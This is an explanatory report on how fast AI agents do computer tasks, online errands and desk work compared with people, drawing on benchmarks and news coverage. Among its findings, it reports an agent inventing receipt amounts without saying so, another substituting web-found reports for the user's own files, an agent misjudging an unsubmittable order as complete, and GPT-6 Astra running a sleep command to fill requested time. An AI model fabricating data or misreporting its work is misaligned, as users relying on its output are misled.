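The agent saved much more time by doing several things per screenshot, as the students' routes had suggested. At its extra-high effort level, GPT-6 Astra took 183 seconds per task when it had to look at the screen after every action. When it could send several actions at once, it took 127 seconds and got the same score. The agent's plan also mattered. In one run of the film-title task, it entered formulas for successive rows and needed seven rounds and 97 seconds. In another, it selected all the rows, entered a single formula and finished in two rounds and 40 seconds. But sending actions in groups slowed Kimi K3 at high effort from 305 to 358 seconds.

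If GPT-6 Astra's model time fell to zero, the 14 seconds of acting and waiting would remain, for a speed ratio of about 8. Most of those 14 seconds are the fixed pause, which a better-trained agent wouldn't need. The agent performed about 19 actions per task. Without the pause, if the program reacted to each action in a tenth of a second, the task would take a little over two seconds, and the speed ratio would be about 50. This is a guess, and it applies only to short tasks in programs that respond quickly, since exporting a video or loading a slow page would take as long as it does now. But it suggests that faster thinking would speed up computer tasks more than it would speed up laundry.

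### Tasks that take people an hour and a half

Few people would delegate a two-minute job if giving the instruction took half a minute, so longer tasks are a more useful test. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the original OSWORLD.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the rules in a PDF and filling in a form on an old-fashioned website. The amounts are in receipts, emails and bank records, and the employee's details are in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. Two of the records disagree, so the agent is supposed to ask the user which is right. The checking program gives partial credit for an average of 27 separate points per task.

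In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Three months later, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 52 of the tasks. At high effort it scored 75.0%, including partial credit, and took an average of 914 seconds, or about 15 minutes. Dividing 1.6 hours by 914 seconds gives a speed ratio of about 6. At low effort it took almost as long, 904 seconds, and scored 68.2%. Kimi K3 at maximum effort was much slower, taking 80 minutes, and scored 28.5%.

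This ratio has the same weaknesses as the one for short tasks, since it compares a median with a mean and uses only some of the tasks. The human times come from two people per task, who also helped check the test. Partial credit matters much more here than on short tasks. If the missing quarter of the credit represents a quarter of the work, a person working at the usual pace would need 24 minutes to finish it. Adding that to the agent's 15 minutes lowers the speed ratio to about 2.5. The ratio would drop further if the person first had to find out which quarter was missing.

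An agent may read the expense rules, compare the claim with the bank charges and submit the form, but still leave errors in the fields or incomplete documents, which can be hard to spot. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agents tested in June spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

GPT-6 Astra's speed doesn't seem to come from giving up early. It earned full credit on 13 of the 52 tasks at every effort level that Aggarwal and colleagues tried. At high effort it averaged 817 seconds on those 13 and about 946 on the others, so the tasks it didn't reliably finish raised its average time. The 13 may also have been shorter tasks, but Aggarwal and colleagues give no human times for them.

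### Single clicks and sliders

People are still faster at the smallest actions. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 kinds of web page element, such as buttons, date pickers and sliders. Its 2,910 tasks each use mainly one element, and they take a person 4.8 seconds on average. One task is to filter a table of invoices to show only late payments in euros.

The fastest setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with numbered labels drawn over the things it could click, averaged 14.2 seconds on the tasks it completed. A person needed 3.9 seconds for the same tasks, so the agent took 3.7 times as long, a speed ratio of 0.27. One other setup came slightly closer to human speed, taking 3.6 times as long. The slowest, GPT-5 mini working from plain screenshots, took 21.5 times as long.

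The comparison somewhat favours the person. One person did each task twice, and Guan and colleagues kept the shorter attempt, although two other people later took about the same time. The models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, but a newer model wouldn't necessarily do much better. GPT-6 Astra takes about 15 seconds per round on OSWorld, so a person would set a slider well before it did, even if it needed only one round.

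Agents often failed to set sliders correctly. Across the models and setups, they succeeded on 40% of the tasks with two-ended sliders and 24% of those that involved resizing a table's columns. People do either in about two actions. In one failed attempt, the agent had to drag a bar to 42%. It found the right bar immediately, but the range from 0 to 100% was only about 100 pixels wide. It kept missing, made smaller and smaller corrections, and ran out of steps at around 28%. A person watches the bar move and lets go at the right moment, whereas the agent sees where the bar ended up only after the drag is over.

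Anything that moves on its own causes similar trouble. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an advertisement drifts across a travel website. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Faster thinking would help because the button would have less time to move.

### Does the advantage grow with the length of the task?

The three tests suggest that an agent's advantage grows with the time the task takes a person.

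| Test | Person's time | Agent's time | Speed ratio | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComponentBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 3.9 seconds | 14.2 seconds | 0.27 | 75% |
| OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 112 seconds | 89.5 seconds | 1.3 | 91% |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 96 minutes | 15 minutes | 6.3 | 75% |

From the first row to the second, the person's time increases 29-fold and the agent's sixfold. From the second to the third, the person's time increases 51-fold and the agent's tenfold. In both steps, the speed ratio rises by a factor of 2.5 to 3 for each tenfold increase in task length. Three points from different tests, one of them with an older model, are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation.

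An agent's time depends mostly on how many rounds it needs. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra needed 6.5 rounds per task on OSWorld and 51 on OSWorld 2.0, and a round took 15 to 18 seconds on both. Each round on OSWorld did what takes a person about 17 seconds, so the agent and the person were nearly equal in speed. Each round on OSWorld 2.0 did what takes a person almost two minutes. Long tasks probably include more work that a model can do in one go, such as reading a page of rules, comparing two lists or writing a paragraph. Agents can also skip much of the clicking by writing code or changing files directly, which made up 78% of the effort OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent on OSWorld 2.0. Moving a slider, by contrast, takes a person one hand movement but takes an agent a whole round.

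Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, which reduces this advantage. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models compared completed any that take longer. By the retry formula, an agent that is 6.3 times as fast per attempt needs a success rate above 16% to beat a person who always succeeds. GPT-6 Astra exceeds that rate across all the tasks, with at least 13 complete successes out of 52. Even at that speed, the June models would have fallen short of it on the longest tasks.

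The length of a task also doesn't determine how hard it is for an agent. Only 11% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than half an hour were easy for the June agents, meaning that the models averaged more than 70% of the credit. Many of the others involved things like the drifting advertisement or checking an edited picture by eye. So the speed advantage probably grows with length, but only for tasks that the agent can finish and that don't depend on quick reactions. The ratio of 6 for long desktop tasks is close to what METR found for software tasks.

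### Asking, checking and knowing when to come back

These ratios leave out the time a person spends writing the request and checking the result. Suppose someone types a 25-word request at 50 words a minute and then looks at the result for ten seconds. On a two-minute OSWorld task, that adds 40 seconds to GPT-6 Astra's 89.5, for a total of about 130 seconds, which is longer than the 112 seconds the person would need alone. Their hands-on time still falls by almost two thirds, from 112 seconds to 40. For a 96-minute task, suppose the person spends five minutes explaining and ten minutes checking, and that everything is correct. The task then takes about 30 minutes in total, 3.2 times as fast as the person alone, and hands-on time falls from 96 minutes to 15.

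A person who wants to come back as soon as the agent is done needs to know roughly how long it will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (*AGENTTIME*, October 2026) asked three agents to forecast their own running time on 222 tasks, which included computer use, web research and programming. They then timed each agent on the same tasks in a separate run with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
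|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8-fold |

People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, but GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts are about three times too high on average, for short and long tasks alike. Someone who relies on a forecast and returns after 15 minutes to a task that took six has waited two and a half times as long as necessary. Dividing the forecasts by three would remove much of the error, but a notification when the agent finishes would be simpler.

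In an earlier and smaller study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked AI agents how long a skilled professional would take. Claude Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long. By these estimates, the agents would be only a few times faster than people, which is fairly close to what the timed tests show.

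When told how long to work, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Fable 5.1 in only 4%. But in 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep. When they asked for about 16 times as much time, the result improved on only about a quarter of the tasks. Someone who tells an agent to spend an hour on a ten-minute job may therefore wait the full hour for the same result they could have had in ten minutes.

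## Booking, ordering and buying online

Booking a flight, ordering dinner and buying tyres all depend on live websites. Aggarwal and colleagues left such tasks out of the short desktop test on which GPT-6 Astra was slightly faster than people. The time they take also depends on how quickly the pages respond, what the site lets an agent do and how often the agent has to ask its owner a question.

### Three searches for one flight

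In November 2026, a journalist for the travel magazine Afar asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight to Cancún from any airport near Washington, D.C., with fixed dates and rules about bags. The agent clicked through the Google Flights website as a person would. The journalist then gave the same requirements to Google's AI Mode, a search tool that answers questions conversationally, and also tried Muse, Meta's personal agent.

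| Tool | Time to find a fare | Fare | What was left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini agent | 21 minutes | $767 | Supply traveller details, approve the purchase |
| AI Mode | Under 10 seconds | $629 | Make the whole booking by hand |
| Muse | 3 minutes | $629 | Supply traveller details, approve the purchase |

The journalist didn't time each stage, but described the Gemini agent going through dozens of screens and pausing at drop-down menus. At 15 seconds a round, about GPT-6 Astra's pace on desktop tasks, an agent could complete 84 rounds in 21 minutes. The Gemini agent then stopped at the form for traveller details, waited for the journalist to supply them in the chat and filled in the fields just as slowly. It stopped again to ask for permission to buy. The 21 minutes didn't include these steps, which took a time that depended partly on how soon the journalist answered.

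AI Mode found a fare at least 126 times faster than the Gemini agent, presumably because it looked the fares up in Google's own data and had no menus to open. It probably didn't think 126 times faster. Afar similarly contrasts Muse-style agents, which get live fares through direct connections to airline systems, with agents that click through the same pages as a person. A direct connection removes most of the rounds that faster thinking would only shorten.

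The test gives no speed ratio because the journalist didn't time a booking by hand, though they judged booking by hand faster and easier than using the Gemini agent. If a person needed ten minutes to find a fare, the Gemini agent would be about 0.5 times as fast as the person and Muse about 3.3 times as fast. The test also involved only one journalist and one route, and fares can change between searches. The tools may not have been doing quite the same task, since the journalist had asked the Gemini agent for a nonstop flight, while one of Muse's suggestions had a tight layover.

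### 153 errands on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites. The tasks included ordering meals, booking appointments and applying for jobs.

An agent that succeeded at these tasks would normally place real orders and submit real applications. To prevent this, a person first did each task and identified the request that would finalize it, the message the browser sends when someone presses a button such as "Place order." While an agent works, software copies that request and blocks it before it reaches the site. All other requests go through, so the agent has to deal with the real menus, logins and forms. A language model then compares the agent's run with the person's and decides whether it passes. For the best agent's runs, the model's verdicts matched a human reviewer's 93% of the time.

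| | Success rate | Median time, seconds | Runs that failed at the 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 593 | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 621 | 5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 1,734 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 196 | 4% |
| People | 100%, by design | 266 | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 took more than twice as long as people, for a speed ratio of 0.45. Counting only successful runs, its median time was 698 seconds and the ratio falls to 0.38. GPT-5.4 was the only model with a shorter median time than people, but mostly because it gave up early. The people were annotators who helped build the test, so ordinary customers might be slower.

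Retrying wouldn't have helped much, since all eight models failed on the same 68 of the 153 tasks. Someone could let Sonnet 4.6 try each errand once and do the failures, about two thirds of the errands, by hand. If the medians are close to the averages, an errand would then take 593 seconds for the model's attempt plus two thirds of the 266 seconds a person needs, or about 770 seconds. That is nearly three times as long as doing it by hand. Allowing 40 seconds for the request and a quick check, the person's hands-on time would fall only from 266 seconds to about 217. Each attempt also cost an average of $7.51 in model fees, which is a large addition to the price of a meal.

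The eight models came out in 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. GPT-6 Astra, for example, fully completed 87% of the short desktop tasks. A higher success rate would save the person more time than a faster agent would. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time would cut hands-on time to about 67 seconds per errand, even if it worked no faster than Sonnet 4.6 and the person still spent 40 seconds asking and checking.

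### Obstacles that faster thinking doesn't remove

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures. In eight, the agent ran into a website's system for keeping out automated visitors. In seven, it stopped before pressing the final button, and in five it got stuck logging in or signing up. In four, it picked the wrong version of a product.

One task was to find and apply for a one-bedroom flat in downtown Toronto, for under $3,500 a month, on the property site Zillow. Zillow's home page required visitors to press and hold a button to confirm that they were human. An agent running GLM-5 held the button for three seconds, tried going directly to the rental pages and then simulated a finger touch. It correctly concluded that the check was there to stop automated visitors. It then switched to another rental site, typed a search and stopped there. The attempt took 697 seconds, and thinking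 100 times faster would have shortened it but not made it succeed.

Greater speed might make agents easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that agents don't type or move the mouse as people do, and superhuman clicking speed would presumably give them away too.

Logins may cause less trouble at home than in the test, where every run began with a fresh browser. An owner can sign in once and let the agent reuse the account. But Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that always require an identity check or a code sent to a phone, and at home those steps would make the agent wait for its owner.

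Whether an agent stops before the final button depends partly on how developers train it and what permission its owner gives. On a skincare site, Sonnet 4.6 put a cleanser and a serum in the basket, went to the checkout and stopped halfway through typing the address. Six of the eight models often got as far as the last confirmation without submitting it. This counts as a failure in the test, but a pause before paying can be useful. Afar gives the example of an agent that confuses the airport codes LAN and LAX and buys a nonrefundable ticket to Lansing, Michigan, instead of Los Angeles. Asking first takes a few seconds of the owner's time and could save the price of the ticket.

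Agents can also be wrong about whether they have finished. Sonnet 4.6 put a Big Mac and 20 chicken nuggets in a DoorDash basket and concluded that both items were correct. The request it sent lacked the basket's identification number, so DoorDash would not have accepted the order, and a user who relied on the agent's account would not have known until the food failed to arrive.

Some companies refuse agents altogether. United Airlines announced in autumn 2026 that it was blocking AI agents from booking flights. Delta and Southwest let approved agents help, but the traveller has to sign in and finish the purchase with the airline, so even a very good agent leaves the traveller some work. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told Afar that when an agent does the buying, airlines lose the chance to sell better seats and extra services, and risk losing their direct relationship with the customer.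 Better agents wouldn't remove these concerns, and might add to them by attracting more users. Harteveldt still expects AI tools to be common in flight booking within three years. If airlines give approved agents direct connections, those agents could also be much faster than ones that click through web pages.

### Pages that change while the agent thinks

Most web pages stay the same until the user acts, but a page for a live auction or ticket sale keeps changing. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 50 tasks in which the screen changes while the agent thinks, including 30 that imitate websites and 20 games. In one web task, the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In a game task, it steers a moving snake towards five apples. The test software takes a screenshot every second, so an agent that needs four seconds to decide misses the ones in between.

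At high effort, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52.2% of the web tasks, compared with 7.3% for people. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. People made a move every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 43% of all 50 tasks in an average run, but on only 36% in all three of its runs. This inconsistency matters for tasks like buying concert tickets, where someone may have only one chance.

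To find out how much the delay mattered, Tang and colleagues repeated the test on six models, not including GPT-6 Astra, with the clock paused while the model was thinking. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks this way, compared with 14% in real time. Gemini 3.8 Flash also reached 70%, up from 24%. A model that thought instantly would get roughly the paused score, so faster thinking would make a large difference on these tasks, though about 30% of them would still be left undone.

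More reasoning improved the results of all six models when the clock was paused, but not always when it was running. Switching GPT-5.6 Sol from low to high effort raised its score from 42% to 58% with the clock paused, but lowered it from 16% to 8% with the clock running, because the better decisions came too late.

In another version of the test, the clock advanced only as the model wrote tokens. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks at a simulated 32 tokens a second, 44% at 64, 56% at 128 and 62% when writing took no time. The gains shrank with each doubling of speed. In real time, Opus 5 completed only about 15% at low effort, although it ordinarily writes about 53 tokens a second. Much of the rest of the delay presumably comes from handling screenshots, as on the desktop tasks.

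GPT-Realtime-2, an OpenAI model for live interaction, took 1.6 seconds per decision at low effort, half as long as GPT-6 Astra. But it completed 15% of the tasks, compared with Astra's 42%.

The people's score of 7.3% on the web tasks is surprisingly low. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Five of them attempted each task, and 11 of the 150 attempts at the web tasks succeeded. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed time to understand unfamiliar rules, while the agents had relevant knowledge and could take in detailed instructions quickly.

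Slow reading can't be the whole explanation, because participants could study the instructions as long as they liked before starting. But they first saw the page when the timer started, so they had to learn to use it while applying the rules. Each screenshot the agents received also came with a list of things they could click. Some tasks, such as closing sales for cancelled cruises while new orders keep arriving, are closer to office work than to errands. Someone who bids at online auctions every week would probably do much better than 7.3% on a site they know. The result is stronger evidence that agents handle complicated new rules well under time pressure than that they are seven times as good as people at shopping.

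### Four rides in a week

So far, few people seem to be using agents for the quickest errands. Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told analysts on the company's November 4 earnings call that AI agents had booked four rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, according to *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That is about one in 635,000 of the week's 320 million rides and deliveries. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said on October 29 that agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders in total." On November 5, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number of agent bookings "very non-material" compared with the company's nearly half a million bookings a day.

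Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that customers take a median of 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order from Uber Eats, so they have little reason to use an agent. If the car arrives six minutes after the order, even an instant booking only shortens the total wait from 6 minutes 50 seconds to 6 minutes, a speed ratio of 1.14. Hands-on time could fall proportionally more, from 50 seconds to ten if the customer speaks the request and confirms it. At two rides a week, that saves a little over an hour a year. But typing a detailed request could easily take as long as using the app. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* quotes a Reddit user who thought that telling an agent about a pizza and a $30 limit sounded like more work than ordering it.

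The low numbers don't prove that agents are bad at these errands. Muse and OpenAI's agent, Dots, had launched only in September, and Dots initially cost $100 a month. All three companies also have an interest in the matter because they are developing their own AI tools. For example, Uber Eats customers can upload a photo of a handwritten grocery list, and the app's AI fills the basket. Khosrowshahi said these baskets are about twice the average size. That may be because people with long lists are the ones who use the tool, but they also have the most typing and searching to save.

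The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, first saw AI agents buying things for customers in the third quarter of 2026. Harley Finkelstein, a senior Shopify executive, told The Canadian Press that the volume was small but growing.

Many customers also don't trust agents to buy for them, with some reason. Rzeczpospolita describes a simulation in which the payments company Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair-styling device. They bought correctly 57% of the time, with the best at 82% and the worst below 29%. At those rates, the customer has to check every purchase, and checking a small one uses up much of the time saved.

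### Errands that can run in the background

Agents have a clearer advantage when an errand involves a lot of waiting or repetition. In a column in The Indian Express, a journalist describes using two agents, Muse and Dots, for two weeks. One errand was to book a table at Sun Moon Studio, a 12-seat Michelin-starred restaurant in Oakland, California. Whenever the journalist had tried, other people had immediately taken every slot. Both agents also failed repeatedly, but Dots eventually got a table for late November.

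The speed ratio is of little use for this errand, because Dots took days and the journalist alone had got no table at all. The agent could keep trying while its owner worked or slept, and the owner spent no hands-on time beyond making the original request. Quick reactions probably helped too, since the tables went fast. But the restaurant has only 12 seats, so the same number of people would get a table however many diners used agents. As more diners used them, those without an agent would have even less chance.

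Two of the journalist's other errands didn't take anything away from other customers. Both agents found a set of tyres online for $80 less than a nearby shop was charging, and filled in the shop's price-match form. The shop had agreed by the time the journalist came home from walking the dogs. Muse also replied to eight job advertisements on behalf of the family's former nanny while the journalist was loading groceries into a car, and two parents answered within an hour. Dots failed at the same job because its browser kept malfunctioning. The journalist was busy with something else, so it didn't matter much whether Muse took two minutes or 20 to send the replies.

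By this reasoning, even the 21-minute flight search would be acceptable if the traveller could ignore it. Afar's journalist objects that fares can expire while an agent works, and that an agent can't work in the background because it usually has to stop for information or permission. These stops do add elapsed time. If an agent stops three times and its owner looks at the phone every half hour, the stops add 45 minutes on average, though answering the three questions may take only a minute of the owner's time. An owner willing to trust the agent with passport details, bag rules and a maximum price could avoid most of the stops by providing them at the start. Booking by hand is safer when a fare might disappear within the hour.

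Some round-the-clock errands don't need a general agent. Flight-search sites such as Kayak and Expedia already track price drops, according to Afar. An agent adds something only if it can also cancel the old ticket and buy a new one at the lower price.

### When choosing is part of the fun

Chesky gave Airbnb's analysts a different reason for the low use of agents. He said that 80% of travellers like researching their trips, and that people want to look at photos, compare homes and decide with their companions. One of the Reddit commenters quoted by TechRadar made the same objection about food, writing that thinking about what to eat is fun and that few people want to become "hyper-efficient at having fun."

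If this is right, counting every minute spent on an errand as time worth saving exaggerates how much an agent could help. Some of the 41 minutes a day that Americans spend on shopping and services is browsing they enjoy. Someone who enjoys spending three evenings looking at beach houses gains nothing from an agent that picks one in three minutes. Chesky's description of how people plan holidays is plausible, though he has a commercial reason to want them browsing on Airbnb.

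The objection is much weaker for tyres, insurance and price-match forms. Even booking a holiday involves work few people enjoy, such as comparing bag fees or copying passport numbers into a form. An agent could do that work slowly in the background and leave the choice of beach house to the family.

At present, though, people seem more willing to let AI help them choose than to let it pay. In an Expedia survey that Rzeczpospolita cites, 53% of travellers were happy to use AI suggestions when planning a trip, but only 8% would feel comfortable letting AI complete the purchase. Two thirds said they would not let it buy or book anything. This reluctance probably comes from the cost of a wrong booking, so it could change if agents become more reliable.

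## Documents, spreadsheets and other desk work

Desk work usually produces something another person has to rely on, such as a budget, a report or a job advertisement. An AI agent can make one in minutes, but the time saved depends on how often the result is right and how long it takes someone to check it.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, timed people and agents on the same office tasks. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired 48 freelancers through the website Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks. The tasks included matching invoices, checking attendance records, writing a job description and designing a company's web page. The freelancers all had relevant professional experience and could use any software they liked, including AI. Four agent setups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands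 running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents took 88.6% less time than the freelancers. An agent that gives up early can look fast, so Wang and colleagues also compared times on only the tasks that both completed successfully. On those tasks, the agents took 88.3% less time, which made them about 8.5 times as fast.

The paper's introduction gives a wider range, 88.3% to 96.6% faster. The 96.6% figure compares numbers of actions, so it doesn't show that the agents were 29 times as fast, as a 96.6% time saving would. The freelancers averaged 981 recorded actions per task and the agents 34. Even the comparison of actions overstates the agents' advantage, because one human action was often typing a short phrase, while one agent action could be typing an entire file.

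The agents were fast largely because they wrote programs to do what people did by hand. They used programming tools in 93.8% of their attempts, and most of the exceptions seem to be agents that got stuck before they found the files they needed. Someone tidying a spreadsheet by hand edits a few cells at a time, while an agent writes code that changes every row at once, and code for 10,000 rows takes no longer to write than code for ten. The agents worked this way even on visual tasks. For the company web page, people browsed templates and moved elements around a canvas, while one agent wrote the page's code directly. Some of the 8.5-fold advantage therefore comes from programming, and a freelancer who could program would share that part.

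### Invented receipts

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of their failures were hard to spot. In one task, the agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered an Excel file without mentioning the problem. In another, an agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for reports instead. This may have done no harm because the reports were public, but an agent couldn't find someone's own bank statements that way.

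Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage agents to invent data if it rewards them for producing any output at all. They also found that clearer instructions could help. When they gave the agent a person's steps for the bills (open each one, copy its figures, then combine them), it completed the task correctly. However, the agent's speed doesn't account for the time someone needed to work out those steps.

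The freelancers sometimes did more than the instructions required. Two of the three who designed the web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while the agents all made only a laptop version.

These models were in use in 2025, when GPT-4o was already old. Newer models are better at reading images and finding files, so the gap in success rates is a poor guide to today's agents. The speed ratio may be a better guide, since it is close to the ratio of about 6 for GPT-6 Astra on long desktop tasks.

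### Handing over one step or the whole job

About a quarter of the freelancers' recordings showed them using AI. Most of these freelancers used it only for selected steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, and they were 24.3% faster than freelancers who used no AI. Those who let AI do the whole task were 17.7% slower, because reading, testing and repairing its drafts often took longer than doing the task by hand.

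The slowdown was measured in only about three recordings. People used AI in about 12 of the 48 recordings, and in three quarters of those they handed over only selected steps. The people who handed over everything chose to do so rather than being assigned to. Wang and colleagues note that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over the whole task, so these people might have been slow without AI too.

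The explanation is still plausible, and it accounts for how an agent can be 8.5 times as fast as a person while the person using it ends up slower. The agent's measured time ends when it delivers the file, before the person starts checking it.

Dividing the work between a person and the AI can avoid some of this. Manus failed one data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus did the rest correctly and finished the analysis in 68.7% less time than a person working alone, a speed ratio of 3.2.

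### What checking costs

Suppose someone needs 60 minutes to draw up a household budget from a year of bank statements. An AI drafts it in six minutes, ten times as fast, but the owner needs 24 minutes to check the draft against the statements. If it is wrong, the AI tries again and the owner checks again. With t for the drafting time, c for the checking time and q for the success rate, the retry formula becomes

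T = (t + c)/q

The table gives the average time to a correct budget, including a case where checking takes only six minutes.

| Success rate | Minutes if checking takes 24 | Minutes if checking takes 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75 | 30 |
| 50% | 60 | 24 |
| 80% | 38 | 15 |
| 100% | 30 | 12 |

With the longer check, drafting ten times faster saves no time at a success rate of 50% and adds 15 minutes at 40%. Using the AI saves time only if q is greater than (t + c) divided by the time the person would need alone. Speeding up the draft further helps less than speeding up the check. At 50%, an instant draft would cut the average from 60 minutes to 48, while halving the checking time would cut it to 36.

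An owner who expects the AI to repeat its mistakes might let it try only once and then do the budget by hand. The break-even success rate is still 50%, but the savings above that rate are smaller. At an 80% success rate, the budget takes 42 minutes on average instead of 38.

Hands-on time falls a little more than elapsed time because the owner can do something else while the AI drafts. At 50%, the owner spends an average of 48 minutes checking, which frees 12 minutes, minus the time spent writing the request. Money is seldom the reason to avoid another attempt, since OpenHands cost between $0.94 and $2.39 per task in Wang and colleagues' study, while the freelancers charged an average of $24.79.

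The owner could also skip the 24-minute check. If one budget in ten is wrong and a wrong one takes two hours to sort out later, skipping the check loses 12 minutes on average, half the time the check would take. For a tax return with the same error rate, where a mistake would take 40 hours to sort out, the average loss is four hours, so the check is worth doing.

### Ninety times faster, or 1.12 times

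OpenAI has measured the cost of checking on a larger scale. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, contains 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. They based the tasks on their own work, such as a nurse's notes, a sales forecast or a legal memo. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

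Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models did these tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but added that the figures counted only the models' computing time and fees. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens when an expert has to check the result. The experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task, by their own estimates, which colleagues in the same field reviewed. Checking a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and succeeded 39% of the time. If the expert tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task after a failure, the average is

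4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

and the speed ratio is 1.12. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the ratio would have been 1.14.

| Model | Success rate | Speed ratio, draft only | With checking, one try | With checking, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

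The fastest model in the table is the only one that slows the expert down. Checking the work also shrinks the savings in money. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than an expert if nobody checked its work, but only 1.18 times cheaper with one checked try and 1.63 times with repeated tries.

These ratios are probably somewhat too low. The 109 minutes come from graders seeing the task for the first time, and a person who had set the task would know what to look for. The calculation also assumes that the expert starts over after a failure. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5's failures, the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but worse than the human version, so it might have needed only a few corrections. However, the experts called about 3% of the failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. The calculation leaves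 out the consequences of such an error if the check missed it.

Success rates were highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. This favors household paperwork, most of which is short, though short tasks also leave less time to save.

### Better models and harder tests

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. It worked at more than 11 times the experts' speed. That is apparently much slower than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 would save experts more time. At 11 times their speed, a draft takes about 37 minutes. If the experts' working and checking times haven't changed, trying once and checking the result gives a speed ratio of about 1.5, and trying repeatedly gives about 2.

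OpenAI later gave figures of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. If GPT-5.5 also took 37 minutes, letting it try once and checking the result would make the expert about twice as fast. Even if the AI were instant and always right, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking its work, and so could be at most 3.7 times as fast unless the checks became shorter.

The newest results compare models with each other, so they don't measure how much time a person would save. OpenAI left GDPval out when it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of the test and rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means a judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns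 per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have been faster partly because it did less. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and wrote 22% fewer tokens on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

GDPval makes the work easier by putting all the context the model needs in the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes the same criticism from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which published a harder test, GDPx, in November 2026. One GDPx task is set during a company takeover and gives the model about 2,000 files to search.

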